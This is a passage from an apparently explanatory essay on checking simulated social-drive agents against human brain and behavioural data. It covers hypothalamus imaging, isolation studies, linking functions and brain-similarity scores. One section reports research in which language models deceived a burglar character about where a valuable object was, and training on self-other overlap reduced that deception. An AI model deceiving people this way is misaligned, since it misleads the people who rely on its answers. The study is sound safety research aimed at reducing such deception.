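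Researchers also can't assume that cells found in an animal study are in the same place in humans. Lee and colleagues point out that human nuclei have less distinct borders than those of other mammals, and that the angle of the human hypothalamus differs by up to 45 degrees in some comparisons.

### Scans of the human hypothalamus

There is some direct evidence that the human hypothalamus affects social behavior. *Functional Neuroimaging of Human Hypothalamus in Socioemotional Behavior*, a systematic review, cites a 1969 report of rage in a patient with a hypothalamic tumor and a 2002 report of aggression that began when surgeons stimulated a patient's brain near the hypothalamus. These cases can't identify the cells responsible, but they are evidence of cause and effect, which scans alone don't provide.

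The review covers imaging studies of parents, couples, other friendly interactions, laughter and social threat. The eight studies of parents included 184 people, and six of the studies included only women. Most used photographs, videos or recorded cries to compare parents' responses to their own child with their responses to an unfamiliar child. All eight reported activity in or next to the hypothalamus.

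These results are encouraging but imprecise. The eight studies report locations spread over 15 mm from front to back and 15 mm from top to bottom, a wide range for a structure the size of a pea. One study places its peaks exactly on the midline, where the ventricle is. The review's table gives a hypothalamic location for every study, so it can't show how often researchers scanned parents and found nothing there. A parent's own child is also more familiar and more exciting than a stranger's, so the activity may not reflect affection.

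The hypothalamus isn't selective for social events either. It also regulates temperature, hunger and the daily rhythm of sleep. *Regional response to light illuminance across the human hypothalamus* (Campbell, Sharifpour and colleagues, 2024) studied how its parts respond to light. A reverse inference from hypothalamic activity to a social drive would therefore face the same difficulty as one from insula activity.

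Two 7 tesla studies from 2025 provide better maps. Both measured *functional connectivity*, which is how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together. However, their participants were resting in the scanner, so neither study measured a response to another person.

Lee and colleagues used resting scans of 104 adults to divide the hypothalamus into four parts. All four had stronger connectivity with a group of frontal, cingulate and insular areas (average correlation 0.12) than with areas for sensation and movement (0.03). The front part had the strongest connectivity. It probably contains the preoptic nuclei, where Byrnes would look for his flag. But it also helps control body temperature, and the researchers suggest that this constant task might explain the result.

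Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Cortical and subcortical mapping of the human allostatic–interoceptive system*, scanned 90 adults and compared the results with connections that anatomists had traced in monkeys and other mammals. They found signs of about 96% of these connections. One of the few they missed was the link between the hypothalamus and the locus coeruleus, the nucleus Byrnes thinks controls arousal. His circuit needs arousal signals to reach the place where the reward is calculated, so this is one of the connections he would most like to see in people, but it may be too weak or noisy for even a 7 tesla scanner to detect. The researchers also left out the septal nuclei, another place where he thinks some predictors may be.

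Task scans at 7 tesla might still miss a deep circuit that is working. *Thalamocortical orchestration of human theory of mind* reports brain scans of 37 people thinking about other people's minds and electrode recordings from eight patients with epilepsy. The researchers concluded that the thalamus, a relay structure just above the hypothalamus, rhythmically controlled a cortical network without any particular spot in the thalamus becoming more active. If the hypothalamus can do the same, an ordinary contrast between two conditions would show only the cortical part of the process.

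### Ten hours alone

*Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the few experiments to look below the cortex and striatum for a human social drive, in this case the need for company. Forty adults spent ten hours alone without social media, email or fiction. On another day, they went ten hours without food. After each session, and after an ordinary day, they lay in a scanner and looked at pictures of their favorite social activities, their favorite foods and flowers.

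Thirty-six of the 40 participants felt lonelier at the end of their day of isolation than at the start. Craving for company averaged 66 on a 100-point scale, compared with 80 for food after fasting. A separate experiment, *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, also found that going without food affected hunger almost twice as much as isolation affected loneliness.

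The researchers focused on the dopamine-rich substantia nigra and ventral tegmental area in the midbrain. They defined this region once from an anatomical atlas and once from the midbrain voxels that responded most to reward and novelty in a separate task.

| | Food pictures: fasting vs. isolation | Social pictures: isolation vs. fasting |
|---|---|---|
| **Region from the atlas** | Higher (p = 0.002) | No clear difference (p = 0.50) |
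| **Voxels that responded to reward and novelty** | Higher (p = 0.001) | Higher (p = 0.01) |

The bottom right result is the main evidence for a craving response to people, but it depends on how the researchers drew the region and which day they compared isolation with. Isolation didn't significantly increase the response to social pictures in either region compared with the ordinary day. Fasting may have reduced the response slightly (p = 0.07), so part of the difference between isolation and fasting could come from hungry people losing interest in company.

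Tomova and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish food from flowers in the midbrain activity of hungry people, then tested whether it could distinguish social pictures from flowers in isolated people. It was right 54.2% of the time, slightly better than guessing. But it did almost as well on the ordinary day (53.4%), so the result is weak evidence for a pattern that appears only when people are deprived.

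After isolation, people who reported more craving for company in a questionnaire had a stronger midbrain response to social pictures (a correlation of 0.36), but their ratings inside the scanner were almost unrelated to that response (0.05). On the two days without isolation, these ratings did correlate with the response (0.35 and 0.37). The midbrain response may therefore reflect how much someone wants company in general rather than how long they have gone without it.

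Outside the midbrain, the two cravings looked less alike. Hunger mainly affected the response to food in the nucleus accumbens and putamen, while isolation affected the response to people in the caudate. This is consistent with a shared midbrain signal and more specialized processing elsewhere, although comparing striatal regions was not the study's main test.

The midbrain is part of the brainstem, so this study comes closer to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem than most. But the dopamine neurons probably pass on a need that other cells compute, and the experiment doesn't show where those cells are. The study also suggests that the compassion / spite circuit is incomplete. The circuit's reward depends on the person Ana is thinking about now, and nothing in it builds up while she is alone. An agent that craved company more after ten hours alone than after one would need another variable, something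 like hunger for people.

### Social need in mice

Neuroscientists can look for that variable directly in rodents, where they can record from chosen cells and switch them on or off. In 2025, Ding Liu and colleagues reported two groups of neurons in the preoptic hypothalamus of mice. One was active while a mouse was isolated and promoted social contact. The other was active when the mouse rejoined others and seemed to signal that it had had enough contact. This supports the idea that the hypothalamus contains innate social circuits, including in the area where Byrnes would look for his flag. But it isn't evidence for the flag itself, because signaling a lack of company is different from signaling the presence of a companion. Mixed voxels are also a practical concern here, since a scanner could easily combine the two groups into one signal.

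*Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* describes a related group of dopamine neurons in the brainstem of mice. Isolation changed the connections onto these neurons, which then responded more strongly when the mouse first met another one. Activating them with light made mice prefer company. *Oxytocin neurons mediate the effect of social isolation via the VTA circuits* traces the extra socializing that follows a week of isolation in adolescent rodents to neurons that release oxytocin. *Oxytocin signaling in the ventral tegmental area mediates social isolation-induced craving* also links the hormone to the midbrain area that Tomova and colleagues scanned in people.

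The cortex seems to matter too. According to *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation*, activity in the insula while a mouse is alone affects how much it prefers company afterward. This is consistent with Byrnes, who expects the cortex to inform the innate circuits about what is going on. It also means that a modeler couldn't reproduce social craving by copying a few hypothalamic cells and ignoring everything connected to them.

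How much of this applies to humans is uncertain. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* notes that researchers have no standard definition of "acute" isolation. It uses the word for anything under a week, and a week is a far larger part of a mouse's life than of a person's. The human participants also knew their isolation would end at seven o'clock, while mice can't anticipate the end of an experiment. The effects don't always agree, either. Isolated mice in the insula study ate more, while isolated people reported less craving for food than on an ordinary day, though they may just have been full because they had been allowed to eat as much as they wanted.

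Behavior alone wouldn't settle whether rodents have anything like the compassion / spite circuit. Rats will free a trapped rat only if they are friendly with it, which sounds like compassion, but Byrnes points out that they might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. He also couldn't find evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

### Pupil size and sweating as measures of arousal

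Arousal may be the easiest part of the circuit to measure in humans, and pupil size tracks it faster than skin conductance does. The circuit uses Ana's own arousal when she recognizes someone, not the arousal she picks up from that person. An experimenter would therefore want to measure her pupils when she learns who she is about to see, before she learns how that person feels.

The circuit then makes an unusual prediction, because it multiplies by arousal. Suppose a friend's happiness is worth +0.5 to Ana at low arousal and a friend's unhappiness is worth −0.5. Here is what should happen if her arousal doubles, compared with a circuit in which extra arousal simply adds 0.5:

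| | Friend is happy | Friend is unhappy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low arousal** | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| **High arousal, multiplied** | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| **High arousal, added** | +1 | 0 | 1 |

If Byrnes is right, people whose names make Ana's pupils widen more should also have moods that affect her more, for better or worse. Researchers would need to measure how good or bad she feels separately, for example through her ratings or choices. They would also have to keep screen brightness constant and avoid people who overwhelm her, since being overwhelmed can feel bad by itself.

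Even a clear result would not be specific to this circuit. Byrnes suggests that arousal may make all good things better and all bad things worse, including winning or losing money. To show that the effect was social, researchers would have to find it in responses to other people's feelings after accounting for how arousal affects everything else. Byrnes also treats arousal as a single quantity, which he calls an oversimplification.

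Byrnes makes a weaker prediction about differences between people. Someone with generally low arousal may barely react to a stranger across the street but still react to eye contact. The circuit would then be active mostly when other people are looking at them, so they should grow up caring more about being admired, relative to compassion. Byrnes hasn't checked this and expects many other things to influence it. Pupil measurements would be a cheap way to start testing it, although a correlation could also mean that caring about admiration makes people react more to eye contact.

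### The case against an innate social signal

Some researchers doubt there is a specifically social signal to find. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who worked on both of the 2025 hypothalamus studies, is best known for the theory of *constructed emotion*, which holds that the brain uses learned concepts to make sense of sensations from the body and has no dedicated circuit for anger or fear. In this theory, the brain's most basic job is *allostasis*, predicting what the body will need and preparing for it.

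In 2018, Shir Atzil, Barrett and two colleagues applied similar reasoning to social life. A baby depends on other people to feed, warm and calm it. A baby that at first cared only about its bodily needs could learn to value people because they have always met those needs. On this view, people would learn to want company as they learn to want money, but much earlier and from almost everyone they meet.

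Zhang and colleagues argue that their results fit this picture because the regions that regulate the body also take part in thought, emotion and perception, so these functions may not be separate. Lee and colleagues suggest that the cortex sends the hypothalamus predictions about the body and gets back error signals. But resting connectivity fits Byrnes's account equally well. He also expects the cortex and hypothalamus to exchange many signals, and a correlation between two regions doesn't show which one trains the other.

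Like the other side, Byrnes wouldn't expect to find a cell group for guilt or jealousy. The two sides disagree about whether any innate signal depends on the presence or feelings of *other people*, as opposed to food, warmth and pain. If none does, neither the friend/enemy setting nor the flag exists, and a modeler would have to get human-like social motives from the agent's upbringing.

The mouse experiments count against the strongest version of this view. Neurons in the same part of the hypothalamus respond to isolation and reunion in mouse after mouse, which suggests that the genome specifies them, and activating them changes how much the animals seek company. Learning could still have shaped what those cells respond to, because every mouse in such experiments grew up with a mother and littermates. The experiments also concern the desire for company, which humans share with many animals.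 We can infer much less from them about why a person would turn down two dollars to punish a stranger, because culture and learned ideas of fairness could have much more influence on that choice.

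## Comparing a simulated agent with human brain data

The fourth premise is that a modeler can map variables in a simulated agent onto signals measured in people. This premise supports checks of the agent's internal workings only if the modeler can choose in advance a mapping that would fail if the agent had the wrong circuit.

### What a linking function specifies

A *linking function* is the stated rule that converts a variable in a simulated agent into a predicted human measurement. It has four parts, shown here for two variables:

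| | Arousal in Byrnes's circuit | Norm prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent variable** | A, when the agent recognizes someone | Offer minus expected offer |
| **Human measure** | Pupil diameter | BOLD signal in a named part of the anterior insula |
| **Delay** | About one second | About five seconds to the peak |
| **Scale** | Wider pupils for higher A | Higher signal for worse offers |

Applying the delay takes some thought because many agents run in steps that don't correspond to a set number of seconds. If an agent handles each offer in a single step, the modeler has to decide whether the agent's variable corresponds to the moment a person sees the offer, makes a choice or learns the result.

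Modelers usually have to estimate the size of the scale from the data, since nobody knows how much one unit of simulated displeasure should change the BOLD signal. But they should decide beforehand whether displeasure raises or lowers the signal, because otherwise an agent that enjoys unfair offers could fit the scans as well as one that dislikes them.

Some variables are hard to separate even with a careful rule. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes lists four inputs that an innate social circuit could use: a person's own feelings, the feeling they pick up from someone else, information about who that other person is, and a crude brainstem signal that a human is present. All four might change at once when a friend walks in crying, so a measurement that tracked one would probably track the others too.

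A modeler who chooses the linking function after seeing the data can easily mistake a chance fit for evidence. With ten agent variables, six brain regions, three possible delays and two directions, there are 360 possible linking functions. If each has a 5% chance of fitting by accident, about 18 will fit on average even if the agent is completely wrong.

### Trial-by-trial regressors

The trial-by-trial matching described earlier uses a *regressor*, a series of predicted values that researchers compare with the measurements. The studies of norm prediction errors in the ultimatum game used such regressors.

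The modeler first gives the agent the same offers that a participant saw and adjusts the agent's settings, such as its learning rate, until its choices resemble the participant's. This step does not use the scans, so they remain an independent test. The modeler then records the agent's variable on each trial.

Next, the modeler converts those values into a predicted BOLD signal, which is slow enough for neighboring trials to overlap. Suppose the variable is 6 for one offer and 3 for another that appears four seconds later. With a simplified response that peaks after about five seconds, the prediction is:

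| Seconds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From the first offer** | 0 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **From the second offer** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| **Predicted signal** | 0 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

The second offer never produces its own peak, so researchers can separate the two responses only if they space the offers irregularly and collect many trials.

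The last step is a regression:

measured signal = b₀ + b₁ × (agent's regressor) + b₂ × (rival's regressor) + other events + noise

The "other events" include button presses and the amount of money on the screen. Because both regressors are in the same equation, b₁ reflects only what the agent's variable explains beyond what the competing variable explains. The modeler estimates the weights from some of the data and uses them to predict the rest.

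This works only if the rival models make different predictions. If two regressors have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), which a modeler can calculate before scanning anyone. For the earlier series of five offers, the gap and surprise models' predictions have a correlation of only 0.19, so the factor is about 1.04. At a correlation of 0.95 it would be about 10, and the experiment would need roughly ten times as many trials for the same precision.

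### Comparing tables of distances

An agent might represent an offer with activity spread over many units, none of which corresponds to a particular voxel. *Representational similarity analysis*, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, tests whether situations that produce similar activity in the agent also produce similar activity in the brain, so researchers don't need to match units to voxels.

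Suppose participants see fair and unfair offers from people and from computers. Researchers record a pattern of brain activity for each of the four conditions, then calculate how different the two patterns in each of the six possible pairs are, often as 1 minus their correlation. They do the same for the agent and correlate the two lists of differences.

Here are made-up distances for a brain and two agents. Agent 1 responds to the gap between the shares (0 for fair offers, 6 for unfair ones), regardless of who made the offer. Agent 2 responds half as much when the offer comes from a computer.

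| Pair of conditions | Brain | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair person, fair computer** | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fair person, unfair person** | 0.9 | 6 | 6 |
| **Fair person, unfair computer** | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| **Fair computer, unfair person** | 0.8 | 6 | 6 |
| **Fair computer, unfair computer** | 0.4 | 6 | 3 |
| **Unfair person, unfair computer** | 0.6 | 0 | 3 |
| **Correlation with the brain** | | 0.50 | 0.96 |

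Agent 2 is the better match, although six distances are far too few for a real test. In their trust game experiment, van Baar and colleagues used a variant of this method that compared pairs of people instead of pairs of conditions.

The method has a serious weakness for studying drives because distances have no direction. If Agent 2's variable fell by 6 after an unfair offer instead of rising by 6, every distance would stay the same and the correlation would still be 0.96. Compassion and spite could therefore produce identical tables. To tell them apart, a modeler would need choices, ratings or a regressor with a fixed direction.

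### Different circuits with the same activity

*Degeneracy* means that different underlying circuits can produce the same output or activity. The classic demonstration comes from a small group of neurons that controls rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different properties. Hundreds of thousands produced activity within the range the researchers had recorded in real animals, even when their connections differed greatly in strength. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, recordings confirmed that animals produce the same rhythm with different underlying structures.

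If a model with a few neurons has this many solutions, a match between an agent and a low-resolution BOLD signal can't identify a unique circuit. But a modeler may not need one. Two brains could calculate the same norm prediction error with different mixtures of ion channels, and an agent that copied either would have the same drive. Byrnes is looking for readable pseudocode rather than a copy of every synapse, so degeneracy is a problem for him only when the matching circuits would produce different drives.

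Researchers can often expose such differences by disturbing the circuit. According to *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, stomach circuits that normally have nearly the same rhythm break down in different ways at extreme temperatures. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes a gentler method. Injecting current into a network shifts the timing of its rhythm and reveals how strongly its neurons are connected.

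Suppose one circuit's output is 3 × gap + 3 × surprise and another's is 6 × gap. If gap and surprise are both 1 whenever an offer is unfair, both circuits output 6. Blocking the gap input reduces the first circuit's output to 3 and the second's to 0. Testing with an offer that is unfair but expected would also distinguish the circuits without damaging either one, and is much more practical in people.

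### Lesions in a microprocessor

A *perturbation test* checks whether damaging or altering a component has matching effects in the human and in the model. The effects of damage are easy to misread, as Jonas and Kording showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip from an early home computer. Engineers already understood the chip completely, so the two could check whether the methods explained it correctly.

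Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Removing certain transistors stopped one game but not the others. Each of these transistors performed a basic operation that the other games happened not to need, but a neuroscientist might have concluded that they were "Donkey Kong transistors." They also analyzed the chip's activity with several popular methods and found patterns, but not a useful account of how the chip processes information.

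This is a good reason to distrust a simple lesion result. If removing a component makes an agent accept unfair offers, the component could produce a dislike of unfairness, or it could just read the number on the screen. The chip experiment is less of a problem for a modeler who already has two or three candidate circuits, because an engineer with two possible designs for the chip could have used the same recordings to reject one of them. For a perturbation test, the modeler should therefore predict a whole set of effects, including what should stay the same.

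### The dispute over brain-similarity scores

Vision is the field where researchers have the most experience comparing artificial systems with brains. They usually report a *brain score*, which *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) defines as a measure of how well a model's internal activity predicts neural responses to the same stimuli. To calculate it, they typically fit a weighted sum of the activity of the model's units to part of the neural data and test it on the rest.

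Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticized this approach in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). Many high-scoring networks recognize objects largely by texture, whereas people rely mostly on shape. Texture and shape are correlated in ordinary photographs, so a network that uses texture can predict the responses of a brain that uses shape. Bowers and colleagues think researchers should run controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time, as psychologists do.

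*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) summarizes several related criticisms. Small changes to the images can alter the results of representational similarity analysis, and simple features can dominate a score at the expense of complex ones. In an ultimatum game, the simple feature might be the amount of money. An agent that tracked only money could then get a high score without the social part of the response, which the modeler cares about.

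In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) defend brain comparisons but want a clearer standard. They reply to Malhotra and Bowers, who claimed that models match a monkey's visual cortex largely because they process image backgrounds. Feather and colleagues point out that the visual cortex represents more than an object's category, so a good model should too.

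The reply is partly right, because if the insula responds to surprise, an accurate model of the insula has to include it. But a modeler who wants to copy a social drive isn't trying to model everything the insula does, so a high score for modeling surprise would not help them.

Researchers may also tune models to raise the score and lose sight of what it was meant to measure. Feather and colleagues respond that scores in vision have leveled off or fallen instead of steadily rising, and that different similarity measures have mostly agreed. They also recommend using several measures. This is somewhat reassuring about past work, but nobody has yet had a strong commercial or safety incentive to make an agent's "empathy score" look good.

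Critics have a stronger case against large networks than against the circuits in this debate, because a weighted sum of thousands of units can fit many signals. Byrnes's compassion / spite circuit has only a handful of variables, and a circuit that small has fewer ways to predict new data well by chance.

### Standards for a match

Feather and colleagues propose a standard that compares an agent with a person as one would compare two people. Researchers calculate the distance between the brain responses of every pair of participants, then the distance between the agent's responses and each participant's. The agent passes this test if there is no statistically reliable difference between the two sets of distances and the agent's distances are not systematically larger. It must also pass a similar test of behavior.

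Suppose two people's responses correlate 0.5 on average after correction for noise. An agent that also correlates 0.5 with people would pass, since it is as similar to them as they are to each other. A study with enough participants would reject an agent that correlates 0.3, but a small study might fail to detect the difference and let the agent pass. It would be better to choose an acceptable margin in advance and require evidence that the agent's correlation falls within it.

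Feather and colleagues acknowledge that poor data can make the test too lenient, and they suggest checking how similarity between individuals changes as researchers add more stimuli and repetitions. Models have reached about 90% of the similarity between individuals on some visual datasets, but were far below it in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys on a task that involved predicting physical events. The examples come from vision, hearing, navigation, language and physical prediction, so they give little idea of how well a model of a social drive would do.

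People may also differ because they have different motives. In the hidden-multiplier trust game, for example, trustees should differ depending on whether they are inequity-averse, guilt-averse or opportunistic. Researchers should compare an agent built to dislike inequality mainly with inequity-averse people, whom they can identify from their choices in a separate session.

Researchers should judge a brain score against the noise ceiling, which they can estimate in several ways. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* compares the methods and recommends which to use. Modelers should choose a method before scoring any agent, because a lower ceiling estimate makes every agent look better.

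*Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) argues that testing whether a vision model has the qualitative properties of human perception, such as sensitivity to an object's overall shape, is at least as important as making quantitative comparisons. For a simulated responder in the ultimatum game, the equivalent might be testing whether it rejects fewer unfair offers from computers than from people. An agent that rejected more unfair offers from computers would be wrong even if it fit insula data well.

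### Imitating the signal

A programmer could give an agent a component that predicts human insula activity but has no effect on the agent's behavior. The component would match the scans almost perfectly even if the agent pursued only money. Training can also produce a misleading match. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) directly adjusted artificial activity to maximize several similarity scores, and found that a high score did not guarantee that the activity represented the task as the neural data did.

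The obvious defense is to remove the component. If the agent's choices don't change, the component was not producing them.

That test identifies components that have no effect on the agent's choices, but such a component isn't always a mistake. Human insula activity may not drive rejection either, in which case an agent whose simulated insula has no effect could be more accurate than one whose insula controls its choices. To tell which agent is right, the modeler has to know what happens when the human insula stops working.

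### Agents that researchers have built

Several teams have built agents that take ideas from the neuroscience of empathy. Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has followed the brain's supposed wiring most closely. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes a network of 130 simulated neurons divided into emotion, motor and perception groups.

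The agent moves around a grid and predicts where each step will take it. When it hits a dangerous object, its movements go wrong, and the prediction error puts it into a "pain" state that turns it red. It sees its own color change, and connections strengthen between neurons that fire close together in time. Later, seeing another agent turn red activates its own pain neurons. It then learns to reach a switch that frees the other agent, which ends the pain in both.

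Feng and colleagues measured prediction errors, simulated neural activity, connection strengths and rescue behavior. They also reproduced "anti-mirror" neurons, which are active when the agent acts but not when it watches. They had set up some of the connections to produce that property, so reproducing it checks that the network works as intended. They did not compare the simulated activity with recordings from people.

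Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, connected a similar network to simulated dopamine neurons. Another agent's distress lowers dopamine, and relieving it provides a reward. The agent loses a point for each step and gains 10 for reaching its own goal, so a detour to help has a cost. The researchers varied its "empathy level" by inhibiting some of the emotion neurons:

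| Emotion neurons' firing rate | Times it helped, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| **95%** | 10 |
| **70%** | 5–9 |
| **45%** | 3–6 |
| **10%** | 0 |

In a second task, three agents could clear snowdrifts, which required a personal sacrifice but benefited everyone. Agents with full empathy cleared about 8.5 of 10 drifts, compared with 6.2 for agents that used a version of inequity aversion.

Zhao and colleagues note that people who score higher on an empathy questionnaire also give more weight to helping, and they present the agent's results as consistent with this. The comparison is weak because they defined the agent's altruistic preference as the empathy reward divided by the total reward. The empathy reward rises with the firing rate, so a positive relationship was almost guaranteed. They did not match the agent's results to any human neural data.

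In Zhao and colleagues' inhibition experiment, the same neurons respond to the agent's own distress and to someone else's, so inhibiting them should weaken both responses. Placebo painkillers appear to weaken both in people. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the size of the two reductions in the agent with the human figures, but a modeler could do so to complete a good perturbation test.

Other simulated agents have also not been compared with human brain data. The group's *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) tested whether an agent that infers others' false beliefs would rescue them in a grid world. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) found that simulated agents reliably shared food only when one agent's bodily need directly affected the other's. Seeing the need was not enough. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference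 Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) is also a simulation study with no human participants.

### Self-other overlap in language models

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, applied a related idea to language models, reasoning that a model might become less deceptive if it were made to represent itself and others more similarly. They cite evidence that brain responses to one's own distress and to other people's are more alike in unusually altruistic people and less alike in people with psychopathic traits.

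Each model received pairs of prompts that differed only in who wanted to steal an object, the model or a burglar called Bob. Training reduced the average squared difference in the model's internal activity between the two prompts. In the test scenario, one room contains an expensive object and another contains a cheap one. The model wants to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks which room that object is in. Pointing him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

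| Model | Deceptive answers, before → after | Self–other difference, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B** | 74% → 17% | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 100% → 9% | 0.527 → 0.527 |
| **CalmeRys 78B** | 100% → 3% | 0.593 → 0.315 |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. After training, the models were still correct at least 95% of the time about where Bob believed an object was, so they had not lost the distinction between themselves and him.

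The drop in deception is large, but its cause is uncertain. The training made the models represent a question about which room to suggest to Bob similarly to one about which room to suggest to oneself, where the natural answer is the room with the expensive object. A model could therefore give Bob the honest answer without anything like concern for him. The effect carried over to a treasure hunt scenario in the two larger models, whose deception rate fell from nearly 100% to zero, but Mistral still deceived almost every time.

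Gemma's result also shows why researchers need to fix linking functions before they see the data. The last column of the table covers the networks' feed-forward layers, where Gemma's self–other difference did not change. The researchers then checked its attention layers, the other main type, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.7. This could be a real effect, but they chose the second measure after the first had shown no change.

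Carauleanu and colleagues used human brain studies only as motivation and did not compare the models' activity with human data. Even if they had, self-other overlap would have been a poor validation target because they trained the models to increase it. A useful target is one the agent was not trained to match.

### A worked protocol

An ultimatum game experiment could compare the three explanations of the anterior insula response discussed earlier: inequality, norm error and general salience. In this version, the inequality circuit responds only when the participant gets less than another person. The norm error circuit also responds to offers made to strangers, and it responds half as strongly to offers from computers.

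The table shows illustrative predictions for a split of $10, scaled so that an ordinary unfair offer produces a signal of 1. The norm error column has its sign reversed because the linking function predicts a higher signal for worse offers.

| Offer | Inequality | Norm error | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected even split:** expects $5, gets $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unfair:** expects $5, gets $2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
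| **Unexpectedly generous:** expects $2, gets $5 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Third-party:** a stranger is expected to get $5, gets $2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Computer-made:** expects $5, gets $2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the last three rows can separate the circuits. The first two give the standard contrast. The experimenters would also need to record expectations before each offer and vary the total, as described earlier.

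Before scanning anyone, the modeler should generate artificial data from each circuit, add realistic noise, and check that the comparison picks the circuit that generated the data. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) ran this *model recovery* test on 20 vision models that could be flexibly fitted to human judgments. Even with millions of simulated trials, the comparison picked the right model less than 80% of the time. Three small circuits with few settings should be easier to tell apart, but the modeler would still want to know the error rate.

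The modeler would then estimate the settings from half the participants and score the circuits on the other half. Suppose the average insula signals for this second group are 0, 1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, in the order of the table, with a reliability of 0.9. The noise ceiling is then √0.9, or about 0.95.

| Circuit | Correlation with the data | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Inequality** | 0.56 | 59% |
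| **Norm error** | 0.49 | 52% |
| **Salience** | 0.92 | 97% |

These numbers are invented, and a real analysis would use single trials, because five averages can't support a firm ranking. In this example, salience nearly reaches the ceiling. A modeler who stopped here might use salience as the agent's fairness drive, even though salience alone can't make an agent refuse anything.

Removing each component would reveal the mistake. Suppose the full agent refuses offers because of either inequality or norm error, and also has a salience signal that controls how quickly it revises its expectations. The modeler can compare the effects of each removal with those of insula damage in the seven patients discussed earlier:

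| | Refusal of unfair offers | Revision of expectations |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent without inequality signal** | Stops | Normal |
| **Agent without norm error** | Stops | Stops |
| **Agent without salience signal** | Continues | Slow |
| **Patients with insula damage** | Continues, with greater sensitivity to low offers | Slow |

Slow revision of expectations could explain some of the patients' extra refusals. Suppose two agents each expect $5 and get three offers of $2. The normal agent moves its expectation halfway toward each offer, so by the fourth offer it expects about $2.40, and another $2 falls short by only about $0.40. The slow agent moves only a tenth of the way each time, so it still expects about $4.20, and the same offer falls short by about $2.20. With α = 2, as in the earlier example, the normal agent accepts the fourth offer and the slow agent refuses it. Slow revision doesn't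 fully account for the patients' refusals, because they also seemed to react more strongly to a given shortfall.

A stroke or tumor rarely removes exactly one function, and the patients' brains had time to adapt, which also weakens the comparison. The modeler could imitate this by damaging several components at once and letting the agent continue learning before testing it. Magnetic stimulation allows a cleaner comparison because its effects are immediate and temporary. Disrupting the right DLPFC made people accept more unfair offers while still judging them unfair, so removing the matching component from an agent should make it accept more unfair offers and leave its unfairness signal intact.
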